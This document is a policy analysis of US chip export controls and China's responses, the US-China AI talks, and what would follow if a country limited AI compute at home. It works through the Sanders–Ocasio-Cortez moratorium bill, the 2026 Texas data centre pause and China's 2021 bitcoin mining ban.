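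| October 2023: tighter chip rules | Export licences for graphite, announced three days later | China had begun to restrict other minerals that summer |
| December 2024: controls on memory and 140 organisations | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, announced the next day | A change of US president was weeks away |
| September 2025: export limits extended to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Sweeping controls on rare earths in October | A wider tariff war |
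| December 2025 and January 2026: H200 sales allowed | Limits on H200 imports | A long-standing push for domestic chips |
| November 2026: limits on renting chips abroad | Threat of countermeasures, followed by a longer pause in the minerals ban | A presidential summit and turmoil at Nvidia |

China's 2025 rare-earth controls were the most effective. CNA reports that both governments then shelved their new measures under a trade truce. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and dominates several other minerals that American manufacturers need. It can therefore respond to a new chip control with a restriction that harms Americans more than the chip control helps them, so the United States cannot assume that each new control strengthens its bargaining position.

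China was much more restrained in November 2026, at least at first. Its foreign ministry called the new rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). Its commerce ministry said the rule violated the two presidents' understandings and promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, the commerce ministry extended its suspension of the minerals ban, days before the suspension would have lapsed.

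Several plausible reasons could explain this restraint. Xi Jinping wants stable relations with the United States before a party leadership congress in 2027. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that China was having "some patience" while different US agencies worked out what they wanted. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought Xi was courting Trump to keep the controls from escalating, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Only her explanation implies that the controls give Washington some leverage.

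On 30 November China announced export controls on advanced humanoid robots. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) describes them as a response to July's US restrictions on foreign robots. China's controls also came two weeks after the chip rule. Nobody outside the Chinese government can say how much the robot restrictions and the chip rule each contributed, or whether China would have restricted these exports anyway, as it has with other products in which it leads.

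After Washington allowed sales of the H20 and H200, Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and restricted imports of the H200. These responses are relevant to Huang's argument that sales would slow China's own industry, but they are consistent with two explanations. China may have been going to pursue self-sufficiency whatever the United States did, as it had set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the broad AI chip controls. Or the controls may have convinced Beijing that American supply was unreliable, so a brief loosening came too late.

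The controls have probably changed Chinese companies' motives more than their government's, since many companies seem to have turned to domestic chips out of necessity. Ma Jihua, a Chinese industry analyst, expects a long halt in H200 shipments to speed up the switch, according to Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026). Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) agree that more curbs will push companies towards self-sufficiency. Chinese state media have an interest in portraying the controls as futile, but companies' purchases of domestic chips are consistent with this view.

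A subtler argument for selling chips is that China already wants its own chip industry but would pursue it more urgently if it fell too far behind. Some exports would keep the American lead modest and prevent a panic. The Astral Codex Ten essay dismisses this as giving up a lead now to have one later. A bigger weakness may be the assumption that exports would reassure Beijing, which turned down many of the chips.

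Zvi makes a simpler objection to the claim that controls backfire, which is that a competitor who does well despite a handicap is still handicapped. He was responding to a joke from a lunch in China, retold by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Selina Xu, that America should also sanction China's men's football team so that it would play better. His objection is right about resources, but it leaves open how much harder the competitor will work.

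### What the talks produced

Tighter controls have not stopped the American and Chinese governments from talking about AI. Biden and Xi agreed to start an official AI dialogue in November 2023, a month after the United States tightened its chip rules, and their officials met in Geneva the following May, according to Fudan University. In November 2024 the two presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory a little over two weeks later.

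The talks resumed under Trump, again with controls in force. *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reported the plan in May. Officials from both countries discussed AI in September, just before Xi visited Washington. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the presidents agreed there on a continuing dialogue, with its next meeting due by November, and a channel for AI incidents. Bessent later said the two sides would use the channel to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

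Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States issued the rule on remote access. Trump did not mention chips in his opening remarks, and they were absent from China's account of the meeting. Bessent said afterwards that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump had suggested in an interview that the United States might allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, once those chips were no longer the best. Selling them on that schedule would keep China a fixed distance behind, and Trump did not present the sales as a reward for any limit on Chinese AI.

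The main result on AI was an understanding that humans must take part in major military decisions. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned it, so it rests on Bessent's account. Like the 1963 test ban, the understanding deals with a danger both sides recognise and leaves them free to compete.

Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since the scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said this was because Beijing could see a fight within the US government and did not know whom to talk to. Critics of the controls would blame a loss of trust instead. The scandal, the new rule and the dispute in Washington all came within a few weeks, so the November talks cannot show which explanation is right.

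The talks also don't show whether China would accept limits on AI in return for chips. Washington could have asked for such limits when it made the H200 decision in December 2025, but none of the conditions it attached restricted how far Chinese companies could scale their models.

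## What would happen if a country restricted sales to its own developers?

No government has limited AI chips at home to slow its own developers. China has kept many Nvidia chips from its companies, but only because it wants them to buy Chinese chips. The closest evidence comes from a bill in the US Congress, a pause on data centres in Texas and China's ban on bitcoin mining in 2021. A restriction at home would probably slow the country's developers if it covered chips of every design. A rival might then catch up in about one year or about five, depending on who got the chips instead.

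### The case for slowing the leading country

Thane Ruthenis made the argument on LessWrong, in the discussion of Zvi's essay. He sorted the US government's possible mistakes in AI policy by whom they slow down. He thought mistakes that slow everyone are good, and so are those that slow only American developers, such as failing to build enough nuclear power plants. Letting OpenAI publish its models would be bad, in his view, because it helps others without slowing American developers. Losing chips to other countries is a mixed case, since it slows American developers and speeds up foreign ones.

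Ruthenis thought even the mixed case could be good. He expected other countries to use the chips less well, or not to use them to speed up artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as people. He gave little weight to the argument that American companies should stay ahead because they are more careful, and said he would rather have three more years before AGI. He also accepted that policies that slow AI, such as tariffs and limits on immigration, can be terrible for other reasons.

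The argument holds only while the followers stay behind. Taking chips from the leading developer delays the next advance only until another developer takes the lead. The new leader then determines how fast AI advances, and it has more chips than it would otherwise have had.

Several replies were about whether China would try to overtake. One commenter argued that DeepSeek-V3's expert layers were a real innovation that Meta had copied in Llama 4. Someone pointed out in another reply that Llama 4 Maverick sends each token to only one specialised expert, while V3 sends each token to eight. Ruthenis called V3's design an optimisation and reserved the word "innovation" for ideas as large as the Transformer.

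Chinese companies' H200 orders and the size of Kimi K3 suggest that these companies would use extra chips to scale, even if they still follow American ideas.

The usual objection in Washington is that a limit at home would give China the lead. Daly (2026), in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, reports that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum compared a data centre moratorium to waving a "surrender flag", and that Democratic senator John Fetterman agreed. Trump wrote in November that "China will take any Data Center that we don't want", according to The Standard's *US Congress gets first post-'Blue Wave' crack at data centers*.

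The forum essay *cruxes on us lead for some domestic ai regulation* breaks the objection into smaller questions: whether American rules would also bind foreign developers, whether American laboratories could effectively move abroad, and how much Chinese developers learn from American ones. If Chinese developers rely heavily on American methods and the outputs of American models, slowing American developers would slow them too, and the American lead would shrink less than chip counts imply. The essay still tentatively concludes that the United States should avoid slowing its leading laboratories much, but this would change if foreign laboratories were further behind than they seem.

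*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold American advantage in compute amounts to a lead of one to two years. It notes that most people who want to pause AI want a mutual pause, so the objection that America would lose the race applies to few of them. In another forum discussion, a commenter worried that a proposed limit could provoke China into racing and then bind only the United States. Someone replied that the United States already has enough data centres to stay ahead for quite a while.

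### GPUs, all AI chips or data centres

A limit on GPU sales would hurt xAI, which relies on Nvidia, much more than Google. Google can install TPUs in its own data centres without selling them, so a law on GPU sales would not affect them. Amazon has the same advantage with its Trainium chips.

The factories could also switch from Nvidia's GPUs to these chips, which need the same wafers and memory. The country's total compute might hardly fall, but more of it would belong to Google and Amazon, and other developers would have to rent from them. A limit on GPUs could therefore make hardware more varied while barely slowing scaling.

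Lawmakers could apply a sales limit to TPUs, because Google buys them from Broadcom, an American chip company that helps design them, arranges their manufacture and delivers the finished chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of two million H100s. That was twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments, and more than Huawei is likely to produce in the whole year. But a company that did Broadcom's work itself would buy only manufacturing services from TSMC, which a law on chip sales might not cover.

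Forum writers raised a similar problem with a tax on GPUs. An AI accelerator is simpler to design than a GPU, so a tax in only some countries would make it easier for firms elsewhere to compete. One such firm is Bitmain, a Chinese maker of bitcoin-mining chips that has moved into AI. One writer thought even a worldwide tax of 100% would delay AGI by only months. If the tax halved the number of chips developers could buy, while compute grew 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, the delay would be about four months.

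A limit on all AI chips could use total processing performance (TPP), as the export rules do, so that it applied regardless of who designed the chip. It would have to cover installing chips as well as selling them. It would still favour companies that already own a lot of compute, because a new competitor that couldn't buy any chips would have to rent from one of them. American companies could also install new chips in Ireland or Japan, unless the limit covered their foreign operations.

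A freeze on data centres is easier to enforce, because a large building with a huge power supply is hard to hide. It also treats GPUs and TPUs alike. But companies could put better chips in the buildings they already have. A B200 has about 2.3 times the H100's TPP and draws about 1.4 times as much electricity, so replacing H100s with B200s would increase a building's compute by around 60% without using more power. A freeze would have to cover upgrades too to prevent this.

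None of these designs removes chips that companies have already installed. A developer could move some of them from serving customers to training models, and its algorithms would keep improving. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a country with a fixed stock of chips would still triple its effective compute each year. The increase would be 7.5-fold if its compute also grew 2.5-fold. One forum commenter guessed that even if the whole world stopped making processors, very capable AI would take only 1.3 to 3 times as long to arrive.

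### How quickly could a rival catch up?

Suppose a country's compute normally grows by a factor of 2.5 each year and the government freezes it completely. After one year the country has 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%, of what it would have had. After two years it has 1 ÷ 2.5<sup>2</sup>, or 16%. The growth rate is Epoch AI's estimate for the chips sold each quarter, but the installed stock may grow somewhat faster or slower.

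If growth then resumes at the old rate, the country stays one or two years behind its old path. It could recover faster if companies bought and stored chips during the freeze, because they could install them as soon as it ended.

The United States has received about 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 and China about 10%, a ratio of 7.2. If the United States stopped adding compute and China's kept growing 2.5-fold a year, China would catch up in about 2.2 years (ln 7.2 ÷ ln 2.5). Better algorithms would not change this result as long as they improved at the same rate in both countries.

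But if Americans could not install any more chips, other countries could buy those chips instead. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, of which the United States has 72, China 10 and everyone else 18. In a year of 2.5-fold growth, factories add 150 units. If China and the others divide these in proportion to what they already have, China gets about 54 and reaches 64. It would pass the United States' 72 units after about 13 months.

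China probably could not buy that many chips, because AI investment there is about a sixth of the American level. Factories would also cut their output if their largest customers disappeared. China would therefore need at least about thirteen months to catch up in compute, even if the United States also dropped its export controls.

China would need much longer to catch up using only its own chips. If it started from its 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Huawei added about a million a year, it would have about 4.9 million by the end of 2028, less than a third of the frozen American stock of about 16 million. In Epoch's optimistic case, Huawei makes 12 million to 18 million in 2030, enough to catch up that year.

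| Source of China's new chips | Time to reach the frozen US level |
|---|---|
| Its own, plus a proportional share of the chips Americans would have bought | About 13 months |
| Enough from all sources to keep growing 2.5-fold a year | About 26 months |
| Huawei alone, in Epoch's optimistic case | About five years |

The last row starts the freeze at the end of 2025 and leaves out China's smaller chip designers. If the freeze started a year later, China would have to match a much larger stock. At 2.5-fold growth, the United States would have about 40 million H100-equivalents by then, and Huawei would probably not match that until after 2030.

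### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in March 2026 that combines a domestic freeze on AI data centres with a ban on exports. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would bar anyone from starting, continuing or upgrading an AI data centre once it became law. This would stop half-finished projects and prevent companies from installing better chips in existing data centres.

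The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. It also covers sites of more than 20 megawatts that use liquid cooling for individual components or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack. Twenty megawatts is enough for about 14,000 H100s, if each needs 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, so a much smaller site can produce a capable model. Whether the freeze applied to such a site would depend on how regulators and courts understood "at scale".

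The freeze has no end date. To end it, Congress would have to pass laws under which the federal government approves AI products before their release, workers share in the gains from AI, and new data centres do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment. Communities would also need the power to reject a data centre, and one of these laws would have to end the freeze explicitly. Congress could easily take more than two years to agree on all of this, by which time the country would have less than 16% of the compute it would otherwise have had.

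The export ban would cover chips, and products containing them, that the buyer meant to use in an AI data centre or to train or run AI models at scale. The Commerce Department would have to block these exports to every country without laws comparable to the ones that would end the freeze. The United States has no such laws yet, and few other countries, if any, would qualify at first, so the ban would cover exports to Britain and Japan as well as China.

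*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) says the export ban is meant to stop a global race to build dangerous AI or eliminate jobs. Without the ban, the chips that Americans could no longer install could go abroad, as in the first row of the table. The ban would also stop American companies from avoiding the freeze by shipping new chips to their own data centres in other countries. The AI Diffusion Rule's quotas, by contrast, encouraged those companies to keep most of their chips at home.

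Together, the two parts of the bill would leave American chip designers with almost no customers for new AI chips. Huawei could still sell its own, and foreign governments would have a strong reason to help it expand. That could help China catch up sooner, although Huawei's shortage of memory would limit its sales for the next few years. The bill also wouldn't stop American developers from renting chips already in foreign data centres.

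Congress is unlikely to pass the bill soon. Daly reported in March that most lawmakers in both parties rejected a moratorium. The House version had only nine co-sponsors in June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) shows that the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce and Foreign Affairs committees. Like the other pending bills, it will lapse when this Congress ends in January.

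The midterm elections improved the chances of a new version. Democrats won both chambers, and in NBC's exit poll 76% of voters opposed new data centres in their communities (MeriTalk, *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027*). On 17 November a group of current and incoming House Democrats called for Congress to pass the moratorium (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). In July, Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on Energy and Commerce, had threatened a national moratorium if his party won the House (Siegel, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*, 2026). His committee would probably handle the new bill.

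Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects someone to reintroduce the proposal but is unsure how much support it will get (Edwards 2026, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*). The bank ING thinks sweeping federal limits are unlikely while Trump is president. He could veto the bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

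Many Democrats also prefer rules about costs. Representative Greg Landsman plans a single large bill that would make data centres pay for their power and disclose their water use (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*). Most voters who oppose data centres seem to object to higher bills, noise and pollution. If Congress dealt with those complaints, support for a freeze could fall even if none of the freeze bill's conditions on AI itself had passed.

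### The Texas pause

Texas took narrower steps in 2026. On 3 August its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of all data centres waiting to connect to the state's main power grid. The grid's operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), stopped approving new connections for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres.

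The agency resumed issuing permits by 16 November. Many news reports announced that the freeze was over, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* points out that only the pause on permits had ended. As of 28 November, there was no public sign that ERCOT had resumed approving connections. Its audit reports are due on 10 December.

The pause looked enormous because more than 1,800 projects were waiting, with a combined demand of 474 gigawatts, about five times the Texas grid's record peak. Developers often request connections in several places and build in only one, and the chair of the state's utility commission said much of this demand would never arrive. In September ERCOT provisionally put 204 projects totalling 66 gigawatts in its top category and excluded 373 others from its first round of studies.

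Developers responded mainly by looking for power that did not depend on ERCOT. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) noted that the order might not apply to projects with their own generators or to about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advised developers in a hurry to consider these options. Some chose to build their own power plants, which the region's large gas supplies made easier, and builders rushed to get permits before a new governor took office (Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn*).

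The first permit after the restart appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project in Texas, according to Kern's *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze* (2026). Kern found that the projects under way tended to have their own power and a committed customer. Reports through November describe developers changing their power supply or hurrying their applications, but none describes a project that left Texas because of the pause.

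A pause of a few months is a weak test, because a developer that has already bought land and ordered equipment would lose more by moving than by waiting. Construction also continued. Zeitlin, in *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers*, cites the research firm Modo Energy's estimate that projects totalling 25 gigawatts are under construction in Texas. A Modo analyst said that if the state blocked only projects without permits, developers should worry more about getting enough chips. Where chips are scarcer than buildings, a short pause on new buildings may not reduce compute.

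Texas may soon provide a better test. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who becomes governor on 19 January, has promised to stop approving data centres until the legislature passes new rules, which could take until May 2027. She has said projects with permits could continue. The bank Jefferies expected her policies to raise costs more than they reduced construction, according to The Daily Upside's *The Lone Star State of Data Centers After Historic Texas Midterms*. But after the elections, the investment analyst Dan Ives predicted that 10% of the data centres planned across the country would not go ahead. If developers leave Texas, many could go to another state, which would leave the country's total compute unchanged.

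### What happened when China banned bitcoin mining

China's ban on bitcoin mining shows how fast a computing industry can move when the largest host country shuts it down. Bitcoin miners run specialised chips that make huge numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and the first to solve it receives new coins. The Chinese government called for a crackdown in May 2021, and provincial authorities closed mines over the next few weeks. In September the government confirmed a nationwide ban.

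The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, estimated each country's share of the world's mining power from the internet addresses of miners:

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |

Most of the early rise in the American share came from the loss of Chinese mining rather than from new machines. Removing China's 46% from the total would have raised the American share from 17% to about 31% even if nobody had moved a machine. Total mining power fell by roughly half between May and July, then recovered by about the end of the year as miners shipped machines abroad and other companies installed new ones. By January 2022 the total was larger than before the crackdown, so mining in the United States had more than doubled.

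China's share did not really fall to zero either. The measured share returned to 22% in September 2021, too suddenly for miners to have rebuilt their operations in a month. The Cambridge researchers concluded that many had kept mining in secret, using foreign internet connections to hide their location. A year after the crackdown began, China was probably still the second-largest mining country.

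AI developers would find it harder than cryptocurrency miners to move quickly. A mining machine needs only electricity and a slow internet connection, and a miner can put a few hundred in a shipping container. An AI training cluster has thousands of chips that must exchange data very quickly, and it often needs liquid cooling and a specially designed building. Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that data-centre projects are faster in the US than in most other countries, so developers who left might wait longer for a new site. It also reports that Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract developers.

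AI companies would probably find it harder to move abroad than Bitcoin miners. The Bitcoin network pays whoever solves its puzzle, wherever they are, so miners have no customers to keep, and when Chinese miners switched off their machines, the remaining miners earned more. AI companies have staff, contracts and customers who may need their data to stay in a particular country. They could train models abroad and keep their offices at home, but a government could still punish them. According to a reply to the forum essay on the US lead, it is very unlikely that American laboratories could effectively move. Canada and Mexico are possible sites for data centres, according to the same reply, but Canada would probably follow American rules if they seemed reasonable.

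Export law is another obstacle to relocation. China let miners take their machines abroad, but an American company would need a licence to send advanced AI chips to the Gulf states and many other countries. Even without the Moratorium Act, the US government could therefore block much of any relocation similar to what followed China's ban, although companies could still move chips to most allied countries.

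The largest AI projects would also be harder to hide. A site that draws 75 megawatts needs a grid connection or its own power plant, and inspectors can find either. A cluster like the one that trained DeepSeek-V3 would need only about three megawatts, no more than a medium-sized bitcoin mine. A government could probably stop the biggest training runs at home, but it would have much more trouble finding the small ones.
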